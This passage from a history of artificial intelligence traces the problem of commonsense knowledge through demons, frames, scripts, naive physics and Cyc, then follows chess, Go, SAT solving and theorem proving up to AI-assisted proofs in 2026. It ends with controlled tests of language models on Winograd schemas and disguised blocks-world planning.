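The story continues with a friend telling Jane that Jack already has a kite, and that he will make her "take it back". The only kite that definitely exists is Jack's old one, but readers know that "it" means the one Jane is thinking of buying. To handle this, Charniak used "demons", small programs that stay inactive until a certain kind of event occurs. When the story suggests that someone might not like a present, one demon starts checking for the present's return to the shop. If anyone returns it or mentions returning it, the demon adds the explanation that the recipient does not like it. The program can then work out which kite the friend means.

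Other stories depend on motives. In one of Charniak's examples, Janet wants Jack's paints and tells him that they make his picture look funny. A program that took her literally would conclude that something was wrong with the paints. Minsky and Papert had suggested a demon for such cases in their 1970 funding proposal. If a statement seemed to contradict normal knowledge, the demon would check whether the speaker was flattering, bargaining or ignorant. If so, the program would draw conclusions about the speaker's motives instead of accepting the statement as true.

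Charniak did not have a solution for every story. In another, a goat wanders into the yard where Jack is painting and gets covered in paint, and Jack's mother asks, "Jack, did you do that?" The word "that" means getting paint on the goat, but it doesn't refer to any earlier word or phrase. Readers understand it partly because they know what upsets mothers. Charniak wrote that his demons would have to be substantially extended to handle this. Minsky described the thesis as "basically a study rather than a debugged system", so it could not show how many demons a program would need to read stories that nobody had chosen for it.

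### Too much knowledge, no rules for it, or no way to find it

People used examples like these to support three claims that they often confused: that there is too much everyday knowledge to write down, that nobody can express it in explicit rules, and that a program cannot find the relevant part in time. If the problem is only the amount of knowledge, more people and money will help. They will not help if the knowledge cannot be turned into rules. If the problem is finding the relevant facts, adding more facts may make it worse.

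Bar-Hillel held that there was too much knowledge to write down, but Minsky disagreed. In *Semantic Information Processing*, Minsky (1968) estimated that a machine would need about a hundred thousand pieces of knowledge to behave sensibly in ordinary situations. He thought a million, if properly organized, should be enough for a very great intelligence, and invited anyone unconvinced to multiply both figures by ten. This probably explains why Dreyfus later wrote that Minsky had hoped to catalog ten million facts.

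Three years later Minsky and Papert gave no total, but their remark that each new problem area "fills a new catalogue" made the task sound larger. Minsky eventually raised his estimate in his last book, *The Emotion Machine*. Section 6.2, *Commonsense Knowledge and Reasoning*, suggests that a person might know about a million things in each important area of life. He could easily think of a dozen such areas, but not a hundred, so he concluded that a machine might need "a few dozen millions" of items, a few hundred times his original figure.

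None of these numbers comes from a count, and it is unclear what counts as one item. Someone who wrote down one fact a minute, eight hours a day, would finish a hundred thousand in less than a year. Thirty million would take one person about 250 years, but a large team could manage it. In 1968, Papert had already distinguished absolute limits on machines from "Economic Barriers", such as a project that needs a hundred years of programming. If Minsky was even roughly right, the amount of everyday knowledge was an economic barrier.

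Dreyfus regarded common sense as mostly a skill, like riding a bicycle, that nobody can turn into a list of facts and rules, so he thought the amount of knowledge was irrelevant. Minsky also doubted that "many small, independently 'true' propositions" could represent ordinary knowledge effectively, but he expected programmers to be able to represent it in some other form.

Minsky's example was the rule that if A is near B and B is near C, then A is near C. A program that applies this reasonable-sounding rule often enough will conclude that everything is near everything else. People use the rule once or twice and then stop. Minsky complained that a logical system had no natural place for advice about when to stop. A rule against crossing the road when a car is coming has a similar problem. A program that waited for proof that no car was coming would never cross, because nobody can rule out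 a car about to race around the corner.

Minsky was most concerned with how to find the relevant knowledge. In section *27.1 Demons* of *The Society of Mind*, he asks what processes could activate the right piece of knowledge about birthday presents "without taking too much time", given how much every listener knows. Dreyfus had raised a similar difficulty in the 1960s, writing that computers would take too long to search enormous lists. Papert answered that nobody reads a whole telephone directory to find one number, because the names are in alphabetical order, and that computer scientists had much cleverer methods of the same kind. His reply answers an objection about speed. But such methods, like the search for bananas and mandolins, help only someone who already knows what to look up, and the reader of Jane's story has to realize that money matters before the story has mentioned it.

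Demons were one way to do this without a search, since each demon responds to its own situation. But the program might have to check thousands of demons against every new sentence, and Minsky and Papert acknowledged that this would take a lot of computation. In the version of PLANNER that their students were using, demons were efficient enough only if they responded to simple patterns of symbols, and the possibility that someone might not like a present is not such a pattern.

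### Frames

In *The Society of Mind*'s terms, a listener needs a whole fragment of knowledge at once. By the mid-1970s, many researchers were looking for ways to store such fragments. Ira Goldstein and Papert wrote in *Artificial Intelligence, Language, and the Study of Knowledge* that AI had become known as the science of heuristic search, but that its fundamental problem was now how to represent large amounts of knowledge.

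Minsky proposed the frame, a data structure that represents a typical situation, such as being in a living room or going to a child's birthday party. A frame has slots for the details of a particular case. Most slots contain a default, a value the program uses until other information replaces it. In Minsky's birthday frame, the guests wear their best clothes, play hide-and-seek, and eat cake and ice cream. The slot for the present has no default, only the conditions that someone must buy it and the host must like it.

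Minsky also attached to each frame the questions people usually have in that situation. For a party guest, these include what to give, whether the host will like it and where to get the money. Jane's wondering about the kite matches the second question. Her shaking the piggy bank matches the third, once a separate frame for piggy banks supplies the fact that people keep money in them. "Take it back" fits a slot in the frame for buying presents, where "it" must be something recently bought. The program therefore chooses the new kite without checking the old one.

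Frames were an answer to the problem of relevance. A program with frames chooses a situation and gets the facts that usually matter in it, so it does not have to search all its facts. If the frame does not fit, the way it fails can suggest a better one. For example, a chair that is much too small is probably a toy. But the program still has to choose the right frame to begin with. Minsky apologized for often describing representations without specifying the processes that would use them. He also asked whether the world is regular enough for programmers to prepare such sets of questions in advance, and thought the answer was "mixed".

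The piggy bank shows why. Minsky thought that most children remember that a silent bank is empty, although many people told him that they worked it out from how hard containers behave in general. If the story continued with Jane smiling and going to find a hammer, readers would guess instead that the bank was silent because it was too full for the coins to move. A program that had stored only "silent means empty" could not make sense of the smile. A program with general knowledge about coins and containers could reach both explanations, but only through the slow reasoning that frames were meant to avoid.

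### Scripts

Roger Schank, a computer scientist at Yale, and his colleague Robert Abelson, a psychologist, developed a similar idea for sequences of events, which they described in their 1977 book *Scripts, Plans, Goals and Understanding*. A script lists the usual steps of a familiar activity, along with the people and objects involved. In their restaurant script, a hungry customer with money enters, orders, eats, pays and leaves. Afterwards the customer is less hungry and has less money.

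Suppose a program with this script reads that John went to a restaurant, ordered a hamburger, paid the bill and went home. It can answer yes when asked whether John ate the hamburger, although the story does not mention eating. It matches the sentences to the steps for entering, ordering, paying and leaving, and assumes that the eating step between ordering and paying also took place. It can also work out which bill John paid, although the story has not mentioned one before. Schank's group wrote a program called SAM that answered questions about simple stories in this way.

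Suppose the waiter trips and the hamburger lands in John's lap. If John then goes home, readers will doubt that he ate it and will not be surprised if he refuses to pay. The basic script, however, implies that he ate it and paid as usual. A programmer can add branches for spilled food, burned food and a fire in the kitchen, but there will always be more exceptions, as there were for McCarthy and Hayes's telephone call. The program also has to recognize when a script does not apply. For example, it should not infer that John ordered food if he was only waiting for a bus outside a restaurant.

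Schank and Abelson knew that scripts covered only routine events. For other events, they proposed that a program should work out what people want and what they might do to get it. This is more flexible, but a person can have many goals and many ways of pursuing each, so the program again has to search through many possibilities.

### Naive physics

Hayes, who had helped to identify the frame problem, wanted to replace toy problems altogether. In *The Naive Physics Manifesto* (1979), he complained that AI was full of small, artificial sets of axioms designed to test particular programs. He proposed that researchers write down, in logic, much of what ordinary people know about the physical world, including how objects support each other, how containers work and what liquids do. He wanted them to put off writing programs that used this knowledge until much later.

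One of his reasons was that a few axioms are not enough to fix what a symbol means. A toy set of axioms for the blocks world might state that if one block is on another, the second is not on the first. But this is equally true of "taller than" and "older than", so only the programmer's choice of name connects the symbol ON with one thing resting on another. McDermott had made much the same point by renaming the parts of programs. Hayes thought the remedy was far more axioms, closely connected with each other. If ON also appears in axioms about weight, falling and balance, fewer other relations will fit them all.

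If the meaning of a symbol depends on many connected facts, researchers cannot learn much about a large set of axioms by studying a tiny one. This is a stronger criticism of toy domains than the complaint that they are small.

Hayes and Minsky agreed that everyday knowledge comes in large, connected clusters, but disagreed about logic. Hayes argued in another 1979 paper that most of what frames could express was ordinary logic in a new notation. He was largely right about the content of frames, but Minsky's complaint was mainly about control. Having an axiom about coins in containers does not make a program consider coins when Jane shakes her piggy bank. Hayes had deliberately postponed that problem. He worked out a detailed theory of liquids, but the full project remained unfinished.

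### Did people have to write the knowledge down?

Frames, scripts and naive physics all relied on people to write down commonsense knowledge, as did Cyc, a much larger project that began in 1984. The examples from language did not show that people had to write this knowledge down.

The examples did show that commonsense knowledge was necessary. Bar-Hillel's one sentence is enough to refute the claim that a program can always find the meaning of a word from its neighbors alone. But his conclusion that no "imaginable program" could choose the right meaning does not follow. He considered only two places where a program could find the size of a playpen, the text in front of it and an encyclopedia that people had prepared. A program could also learn the size from thousands of other texts that mention children sitting in playpens and people putting pens in their pockets, even if none of them states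 it.

A serious objection to learning from text was that text should be a poor source of the knowledge that programs lacked. As Schank pointed out in a passage that Minsky quotes, speakers try to be brief and leave out whatever they expect listeners to assume. Minsky and Papert did want their system to learn from books, but expected new subjects to remain hard work until it had a schoolchild's general knowledge. If so, a program could not get its common sense from reading, because it would need common sense to read well.

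Language models avoid this circle because they can start training without any common sense. They predict words badly at first and improve as their weights change, and learning which things fit inside others helps them predict. Their success also shows that much unstated knowledge leaves traces in what people write. Researchers later built sets of sentences like Bar-Hillel's, the best known being Winograd schemas, to measure how reliably models use such knowledge.

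## Later systems as tests of the diagnoses

Each explanation of the early failures implies a remedy: faster computers, better search methods, more hand-coded knowledge, or programs that learn. Over the next fifty years, researchers tried all of these. Most wanted to build useful systems or win games rather than to settle Lighthill's quarrel with his critics, so they often combined several remedies. Even so, the results show which predictions failed and what had changed by then.

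### Chess

McCarthy's £250 was half of his side's stake in a bet with David Levy, a Scottish chess player and International Master, one rank below grandmaster. *The Levy Bet* (Levy and Newborn, 1982) describes how Levy offered to bet McCarthy £500 that no program would beat him in a match within ten years. Michie, their host that evening, took half of McCarthy's side of the bet.

Computer History Museum's *Levy's Bet* quotes Levy as saying he saw no point in a formal match until 1977, because the programs were too weak. In 1978 he played Chess 4.7, running on a CDC Cyber 176 mainframe, at an exhibition in Toronto. According to Chess Programming Wiki's *Levy versus Chess 1978*, he won three games, lost one and drew one. Two of his wins came from quiet openings, in which looking a few moves ahead reveals little. He lost the fourth game after choosing the Latvian Gambit, a risky opening that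 leads to sharp exchanges, where a program that examines every short line rarely blunders. Levy reported in a letter, reproduced on Chess Programming Wiki, that McCarthy, Michie and Papert, who had joined the bet later, all paid promptly.

Levy was too pessimistic about the longer term. In 1973 he speculated that no program would become an International Master before the turn of the century, and that an electronic world champion belonged in science fiction (passage reprinted on the book-trading site PaperBackSwap). In 1989 he lost 0–4 to Deep Thought, the predecessor of Deep Blue (Chess Programming Wiki).

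Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat Kasparov in 1997, relied mainly on speed. Each of its 480 custom chips searched 2 to 2.5 million positions a second (Hsu, 1999, *IBM's Deep Blue Chess Grandmaster Chips*), but they could not all stay busy, and in practice the machine examined 100 to 200 million positions a second. At the higher speed, it could examine 3.6 × 10<sup>10</sup> positions in three minutes. With 30 possible moves in each position, that is enough to look seven steps ahead without alpha-beta pruning, or about fourteen in the best case with it. Deep Blue averaged about twelve, and looked much further along lines that seemed critical.

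A program had therefore reached world-champion level without the flexible store of patterns that McCarthy had expected master play to require. It did contain plenty of chess knowledge, including a position-scoring formula with about 8,000 features and openings that grandmasters had helped IBM prepare. But people had supplied this knowledge, much as Lighthill described, and the program could use it only for chess.

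McCarthy (1997) wrote in *AI as Sport* that Deep Blue needed many millions of times as much computing as a human player, and took this as a measure of how little anyone understood about intelligence. Around 1969, chess programmers stopped having the computer discard unpromising moves and had it examine all of them. This improved play, but it was practical only because a chess position has few moves, about 40 by McCarthy's count.

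McCarthy imagined "wide chess," played on a board of 8 by 32 squares. People would play it almost as well as ordinary chess, because they would think about each part of the board separately and then consider how the parts affect each other. A program that treats the position as a whole would have roughly four times as many moves to consider at each step, so a search that reached fourteen steps ahead in ordinary chess would reach only about ten. McCarthy thought programs could play champion-level chess with vastly less computing, and wanted tournaments that strictly limited how much they used.

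### Go

Go was a harder test because players can place a stone on any of up to 361 points each turn, and nobody had managed to write a good formula for scoring positions. McCarthy had written in 1974 that a successful Go program would certainly have to divide the board into smaller problems and combine the results. In 1997 he still thought this was necessary, and he believed nobody knew how to make a computer do it well.

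DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, had its program learn heuristics instead. In March 2016 AlphaGo, which had learned partly from records of games between people, beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, describes AlphaGo's successor, AlphaGo Zero, which learned only by playing itself, starting with random moves.

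AlphaGo Zero has a single neural network that gives, for any position, a probability for each possible move and an estimate of who will win. These replace the heuristics that people used to write by hand for choosing which moves to examine and for scoring positions.

The program then simulates one line of play after another. At each position it picks the move with the highest Q + U, where Q is the average estimate from earlier lines that included the move and U is a bonus proportional to P / (1 + N). P is the network's probability for the move, and N is the number of times the search has tried it. A move with a probability of 0.4 that the search has tried three times gets the same bonus as an untried move with a probability of 0.1. The search therefore concentrates on moves that look good but also tries some of the others. During training, the program simulated 1,600 lines before each move,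 which took about 0.4 seconds, and then chose which move to play, favoring those it had tried most often.

These searches also train the network. After each round of games, the training procedure adjusts the network's weights, θ, to reduce

(z − v)<sup>2</sup> − Σ π log p + c‖θ‖<sup>2</sup>

The first term penalizes wrong predictions of the winner, where z is the actual result (+1 for a win, −1 for a loss). The second term is smallest when p, the probability the network gave each move, matches π, the probability the search gave it. The third term discourages very large weights. The network thus learns to guess immediately what the search found by examining 1,600 lines, and the next search starts from better guesses.

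Silver and colleagues also tested the trained network without search, having it play whichever move it rated most probable. It scored 3,055 on the Elo scale, where a 200-point gap means the stronger player wins about 75 percent of the time. That made it nearly as strong as the version of AlphaGo that beat the European champion Fan Hui, a professional, in 2015, which scored 3,144 using search and 176 graphics processors. With search, AlphaGo Zero scored 5,185. If the scale holds over such a large gap, the network alone would win only about one game in 100,000 against the full program.

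These scores do not neatly separate knowledge from search, because the network acquired its knowledge from games in which search had chosen the moves. The team's other comparisons are more informative about methods. When the researchers trained different versions of the network on the same fixed set of games, two design changes each added about 600 points, so better data did not cause the gains. After three days of training, AlphaGo Zero won 100–0 against the version that had beaten Lee, although it ran on 4 of Google's TPU chips and its opponent on 48.

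AlphaGo Zero did not need human knowledge of Go, and such knowledge may have been a handicap. The team trained a second network to imitate expert players. It predicted their moves better than the self-taught AlphaGo Zero did, but AlphaGo Zero was beating it within a day. AlphaGo Zero was slow to understand ladders, long forced sequences that are among the first things human beginners learn.

The method also worked for other games. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) applied a slightly more general version, AlphaZero, to chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess), giving it only the rules. When Lighthill surveyed the field, researchers did not think learning programs were applicable to chess. After four hours of training, AlphaZero was stronger than Stockfish, a leading conventional chess program. It won 28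 games of a 100-game match against Stockfish and drew the rest. AlphaZero examined 80,000 positions a second, compared with 70 million for Stockfish.

Chess programmers objected that Stockfish had too little memory and an unsuitable time limit in this match. DeepMind later ran a fairer match of 1,000 games, in which AlphaZero won 155 and lost 6. Stockfish's developers added a small neural network to score positions in 2020, and by 2023 they had removed the handwritten formula. Stockfish kept alpha-beta search, so the lasting change was that its heuristics for scoring positions were learned instead of written by hand.

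AlphaZero's success partly supports McCarthy's claim that good play needs knowledge of patterns and far less search. He was wrong that people would have to find a way to put the patterns into the program, or write a procedure for dividing up the Go board. The network may have learned to treat parts of the board separately, but nobody programmed it to. Learning these patterns did require enormous computing power. AlphaZero generated its practice games on 5,000 TPUs, whose combined peak speed equaled that of several hundred billion KA-10s.

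Both games are still toy domains, in which the program can play millions of times and determine for certain who won. A program cannot practice going to a birthday party this way unless someone first writes down the rules of parties. The method extended to new games, but DeepMind trained a separate network for each one.

### Cyc and hand-entered knowledge

Cyc was the largest attempt to write down everyday knowledge. Douglas Lenat began it in 1984 at a research consortium of American companies in Austin, Texas, and later moved it to his own company, Cycorp. He wanted to record what encyclopedias leave out because every reader already knows it, such as that people who die stay dead. He expected that after his staff had entered this knowledge by hand for about ten years, Cyc would know enough to learn mostly by reading. This was his way around the problem, raised by Minsky and Papert, that a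 program needs common sense before it can learn much from books.

In 1986 Lenat estimated that building Cyc would take 250,000 rules and 350 person-years. Yuxi Liu's *Obituary for Cyc* (2025), a critical retrospective, puts the total after forty years at about 30 million assertions, 2,000 person-years and $200 million. The number of assertions roughly matches Minsky's final estimate of how many items a person knows, though the two counts may not measure the same thing. Cyc still could not learn most of what it lacked by reading.

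Lenat's team had to solve several problems that the critics of the 1970s had raised. Keeping all of Cyc's facts in a single consistent set proved unworkable. For example, vampires exist in *Dracula* but not in the real world. Cyc therefore divides its knowledge into thousands of contexts, each of which only has to be internally consistent. General theorem proving was also too slow, as it had been for Green's QA3, so the team wrote and came to rely on more than 1,100 specialized reasoning programs, each of which handles one kind of problem quickly.

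Cyc has had few independent tests. Vaughan Pratt, a computer scientist at Stanford, went to a demonstration in 1994 with a long list of everyday questions and found that Cyc lacked the facts to answer many of them. In 2003 Vulcan, a company owned by Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen, had three teams encode about 70 pages of a chemistry textbook and then gave their systems exam questions. Cycorp's system came last, although it had by far the largest store of general knowledge. Lenat had expected general knowledge to make new subjects easier to add, but it gave no visible advantage here, though one chemistry exam is a narrow test of common sense.

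Lenat and the psychologist Gary Marcus defended Cyc in *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI* (2023), arguing that it can carry out long chains of reasoning and show every step, which language models cannot reliably do. They proposed combining the two, with Cyc checking what a language model produces. Cycorp has also had paying customers for decades, including hospitals and government agencies. But much of this work is private, and in 2015 Marcus and Ernest Davis wrote that nobody had published a systematic evaluation of Cyc. *Between the Booms*, a Communications of the ACM history of AI after the 1980s, says flatly that efforts to encode background knowledge systematically have failed.

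That verdict is fair if the goal was a program with general common sense. Cyc is good evidence against the hope that enough hand-entered facts would produce one. It is weaker evidence against Minsky and Papert, who had warned that a huge database would not work unless someone found the right way to organize it. Lenat's contexts and specialized reasoners may have been the wrong way.

### Scoring Lighthill's forecasts

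Lighthill did not make a formal list of predictions, but Lighthill was specific about several tasks and looked twenty-five years ahead, to about 1997.

| What Lighthill wrote in 1972 | What happened | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Recognition of handwritten characters "appears completely out of reach" | Commercial machines were reading handwritten digits on checks by 1996 | Wrong, at least for digits |
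| Learning to recognize spoken words appears feasible only for a tiny vocabulary | IBM had a 5,000-word system by 1984, and home computers took dictation by the late 1990s | Wrong |
| Prospects are poor for translation programs versatile enough to be commercially valuable | Programs for narrow subjects worked well from the 1970s, while general ones stayed rough until after 2000 | Mostly right for his period |
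| The 1970s are too early for tutoring programs that converse about a substantial subject | Nobody built a practical one in that decade | Right |
| AI will split into separate fields tied to their applications | By the early 2010s researchers had dispersed among about a dozen specialized conferences | Right for a time |
| No general system will learn and handle a large store of knowledge in the 20th century, as most who had studied the work concluded | None appeared | Right |

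Lighthill's predictions were much more accurate than those of the scientists who had written to him about an all-purpose intelligence in the 1980s and machines beyond human intelligence by 2000. But he was wrong to think that programs worked only when people built in detailed knowledge of the subject. In speech recognition, the systems that broke through contained less of this knowledge than their rivals.

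Most language researchers in the 1970s would have agreed with Lighthill about the need for knowledge. Communications of the ACM gives their standard example, the sentences "Time flies like an arrow" and "Fruit flies like a banana". To tell that "flies" is a verb in one and a noun in the other, a program apparently has to know that fruit flies exist and time flies do not. Fred Jelinek's group at IBM ignored such knowledge. Its program used a large collection of text to estimate how likely each word was to follow the ones before it. If a sound could be either "objection" or "abjection", the program would choose "objection" after "the judge overruled the", because that sequence is more common. The group's largest collection of text, 100 million words, came from legal documents that IBM had transcribed while defending itself in antitrust cases.

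The 1984 version of IBM's speech recognizer had to run overnight on a mainframe to transcribe each sentence. By the end of the 1990s, programs using the same basic approach were transcribing continuous speech on home computers. This is one of the clearest cases where hardware was the obstacle. McCarthy had objected that if brute-force solutions to AI problems existed, Moravec should have been able to demonstrate one running slowly. IBM did this for speech transcription eight years later, but Jelinek's group there had first needed a new method and far more text than earlier researchers had used.

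Handwriting recognition followed a similar course. From the mid-1980s, researchers at Bell Labs trained neural networks on handwritten digits supplied by the US Postal Service. They used backpropagation, a method for training networks with several layers. Minsky and Papert had expected this kind of learning to be sterile. Ten digits are a small domain, but people write them in many styles, and nobody had written rules that covered every style.

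Neural networks later reversed some of the fragmentation that Lighthill had predicted. In 2009 Geoffrey Hinton and two graduate students used them at Microsoft and within months matched a speech system that a large company had worked on for more than a decade. Similar networks then became the dominant method in image recognition, translation and Go, and specialists who had stopped going to the same conferences were again using the same methods.

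### From stalled provers to the Riemann hypothesis

Theorem provers advanced more slowly than chess programs. In 1996, William McCune's program EQP proved the Robbins conjecture, an algebra problem open since the 1930s, after searching for about eight days. EQP belonged to the same family as Robinson's resolution provers, with special methods for handling equations, so its proof showed that the old approach could produce new mathematics on a suitable problem.

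Satisfiability solvers improved far more. The classic procedure guesses whether one variable is true, works out what follows, guesses another, and backs up when it reaches a contradiction. Suppose it guesses that A is true, makes fifty unrelated guesses, then guesses that B is true and hits a contradiction that A and B cause by themselves. If it backs up one guess at a time, it may rediscover this contradiction under each of the 2<sup>50</sup> combinations of the guesses in between. In 1996 João Marques-Silva and Karem Sakallah published a solver that traced each contradiction back to the guesses that caused it. In this example, it would add "A and B are not both true" to the formula and never try that combination again.

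Robinson's resolution could derive every statement that these solvers learn. QA3 failed because it had no good way to choose among the many statements it could derive, while the newer solvers derive the ones that explain a contradiction they have just met. In 2016 Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek used such a solver on an old question, whether the whole numbers can be colored red and blue so that no three numbers with a<sup>2</sup> + b<sup>2</sup> = c<sup>2</sup> all have the same color. This is possible for the numbers up to 7,824 but no further. There are more than 10<sup>2,300</sup> ways to color the numbers up to 7,825. The solver ruled them all out in two days on 800 processors, and its proof took up 200 terabytes.

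These solvers work only on problems that people have stated as finite formulas, and most of mathematics does not fit that form. A general prover has to invent intermediate results and choose among an unlimited number of possible steps. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof, which solved three of the six problems from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, adapted AlphaZero's method to this task. A neural network suggests steps and estimates how promising each partial proof is, and a search explores the suggestions. Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, rejects any step that does not follow. The network then trains on the proofs that Lean accepts, much as AlphaZero trained on the results of its games.

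This arrangement works because checking a proof is much easier than finding one. The network's suggestions can often be wrong without making the final result unreliable, since a wrong step only wastes time. QA3 could also check its own steps, but it had no learned way to choose which ones were worth trying.

In 2026 AI systems began to solve famous open problems. In September OpenAI released a solution to the Navier-Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. On November 20 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He found the proof with Claude, the company's language model. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that he published it in Lean instead of writing a conventional paper. The proof has 17 million lines,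 probably more than all the Lean code people had ever written. *Anthropic Mathematician Claims He's Solved the Riemann Hypothesis Using Claude* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) gives its length as more than 250,000 pages.

No one could referee a proof of that length in a day by reading it. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it the next day because the hypothesis was stated correctly, the code compiled, it proved that exact statement, and several separate checking programs accepted every step. Sutherland's *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) found that all 175,187 parts of the code compiled and that the proof relied only on Lean's three standard axioms. One independent checker accepted the whole proof in under half an hour.

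The check on the statement matters because a computer will accept a valid proof of the wrong theorem. Someone could attach the name "RiemannHypothesis" to a trivial statement, as programmers in McDermott's day attached "UNDERSTAND" to a loop. To guard against this, the Lean community used two independent tools to compare Alpöge's theorem with a version that experts had already vetted.

The proof refutes the view that the combinatorial explosion keeps computers from proving deep theorems, though it does not contradict the theorems of the 1970s. It is harder to judge how much of the credit belongs to search, because a finished proof does not show how many failed attempts came before it. Alpöge worked on the problem with Claude, so the result is evidence about a mathematician and a program working together.

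### Comparing old and new programs on the same hardware

Hardware, data and methods improved together, so a success in 1997 or 2026 cannot by itself show which of them was missing in 1973. One way to separate the effect of hardware from that of methods is to run new programs on old machines, or old programs on new ones.

In 2020 Johannes Fichte, Markus Hecher and Stefan Szeider compared satisfiability solvers from about twenty years earlier on a modern computer with modern solvers on a twenty-year-old computer. They concluded that better methods had contributed at least as much as better hardware. In the same year Michael Hippke made a similar comparison for chess in *Measuring hardware overhang*, and estimated that a recent version of Stockfish, running without a neural network on a 1994 home computer, would have matched Deep Blue's strength. McCarthy had been right that champion-level chess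 needed far less computing than IBM used.

Hardware still mattered, because Stockfish's programmers found their improvements by playing huge numbers of test games on modern machines. A programmer in 1994 could have run the finished program but would have had great difficulty developing it. Moravec made this argument for more computing power in 1976.

Data complicates the comparison further. In 2012 Hinton and two students, Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever, won an image recognition competition by a wide margin with AlexNet, a neural network similar in basic design to the digit-reading networks of the 1990s. They trained it for five or six days on two graphics processors, using 1.2 million labeled photographs from a collection that did not exist before 2009. The same training would have taken about a century on a typical home computer of 1998. A researcher who had thought of the right network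 in 1998 would have lacked both the pictures to train it on and a practical way to find out that it worked.

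## Controlled tests of language models on the old problems

Nobody designed language models to stack blocks or follow stories about piggy banks, so the old problems are a fair test of how far the models' general training extends. A controlled test repeats a task many times and changes one thing at a time, such as the names of the actions or the number of disks in a puzzle. Models improve so fast that a score from 2023 is already out of date, but researchers can reuse a good test design on newer models.

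### Winograd schemas

Winograd's thesis on SHRDLU contains a sentence that inspired a famous test of common sense: "The city councilmen refused the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence." Readers take "they" to mean the councilmen, but if "feared" is changed to "advocated", they take it to mean the demonstrators. Both versions have the same grammar, so readers must rely on what they know about councils, demonstrators and permits.

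In 2010 the computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed testing programs on such pairs, which he named Winograd schemas. *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2022) tells the history of the test. In the standard example, a trophy doesn't fit in a suitcase because "it" is too large or too small. "It" is the trophy in the first version and the suitcase in the second. Choosing correctly takes the same knowledge about sizes and containers as Bar-Hillel's box in the pen.

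The pairs prevent simple tricks from working. A program sees one sentence from each pair, chosen at random, and has to identify what the pronoun refers to. If it always chose the nearest noun, it would be right for only one of the two versions, so it would average 50 percent, the same as guessing. People score about 95 percent. Levesque also ruled out sentences that word associations could settle. A schema about a race car passing a school bus because it was going so "fast" would be too easy, since "race car" and "fast" often appear together.

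The only formal contest was held in 2016. Six programs tried 60 similar pronoun problems from published texts, and the best scored 58 percent. Most of the others used hand-written knowledge that covered only the published examples, and they did no better than chance on new ones. Language models then raised the best score on a standard set of 273 sentences from 72.5 percent in May 2019 to 90.1 percent that November.

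Some of these sentences were easier than Levesque intended. In one, a tree crashes through the roof of a house and the owner has to get "it" repaired. People often write about repairing roofs and rarely about repairing trees, so a program can choose the roof without understanding what happened. Researchers found 37 sentences of this kind among the 273. These sentences cannot account for the high scores, because a program that got all 37 right by association and guessed the other 236 would average only 57 percent.

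Leaked answers are a more serious problem. Davis and his colleagues published the schemas on the web, where companies collect text to train their models, so a model may have seen a sentence together with its answer. Kocijan and colleagues cite experiments by Yanai Elazar and others in which the models of 2021 did much worse after corrections for leaks, easy associations and lenient scoring. One correction gave credit only when a model got both sentences of a pair right, which lowers the score for guessing from 50 to 25 percent. Davis also wrote 60 schemas that he never published, which would make a cleaner test.

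WinoGrande, a much larger set from 2019, was meant to be harder to beat. Its makers paid people online to write tens of thousands of problems and used a program to remove those that could be solved by word association. OpenAI reported a score of 87.5 percent for GPT-4 in 2023. But Kocijan and colleagues write that many of the problems are flawed and do not come close to meeting Levesque's conditions. Even Davis, an expert, could write only about three good schemas an hour. When a question has no clearly correct answer, getting it "wrong" does not show a lack of common sense, so small differences between high scores on WinoGrande mean little.

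Douglas Hofstadter, who wrote *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, warned Davis in 2011 that engineers would find clever tricks for this one kind of sentence without making progress on understanding. Kocijan and colleagues think he was right. Their judgment seems too harsh, because the winning systems were general language models that researchers had adapted to the test with some extra training, and the same models also improved at many other tasks. Levesque's pronoun problem is solved. A few hundred sentences can't show whether machines have common sense in general, and the failures that Kocijan and colleagues listed in 2022 came from much weaker systems than today's.

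### Blocks under other names

McDermott, who had proposed renaming the "UNDERSTAND" loop, later used renaming to test planning programs. According to *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* (2023), he introduced domains with disguised names into the 1998 international planning competition to check that the planners worked in any domain. Karthik Valmeekam, Subbarao Kambhampati and colleagues used the same disguise to test language models in *PlanBench* (2022), a set of tests that includes 600 blocks-world problems.

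The model gets the rules, a starting arrangement and a goal, and has to write a plan, which a separate program checks. The disguised version, Mystery Blocksworld, keeps the rules but changes the words, so swapping the original names back gives an ordinary blocks problem with the same solution. *Chasing Progress, Not Perfection* (2024) lists one set of replacements, in which picking up a block becomes "attack", putting it down becomes "succumb", stacking it on another becomes "overcome", and a block on top of another "craves" it.

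Renaming the actions in a blocks-world problem separates planning from recall, because a planner needs only the rules. These specify which facts an action requires and which it changes, whether the action is called "stack" or "overcome". A model that relies on remembered text about stacking blocks loses the words that would help it retrieve that text. GPT-4 solved about a third of the ordinary problems, but only 26 of the 600 with misleading names and 12 of the 600 with random ones. *Chasing Progress, Not Perfection* describes a language model trained to plan in the ordinary blocks world. On disguised problems, the model tended to revert to the original action names.

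Models that write out long reasoning before answering did better. *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (2024) tested OpenAI's o1 family, the first widely used models of this kind, and reported correct plans for 224 of 600 problems with random names. The problems took an average of 111 seconds each. Fast Downward, a conventional planning program, solved all 600 in about a quarter of a second each.

A low score on disguised problems is harder to interpret than a high one. People would also find it harder to plan if they had to remember that "craves" means "is on top of", but that wouldn't show that they cannot plan. In *Fluid Representations in Reasoning Models* (2026), the open model QwQ-32B did very well on both ordinary and disguised problems, but its correct solutions to the disguised ones typically took 15,000 to 20,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) of reasoning, far more than the ordinary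 ones took.

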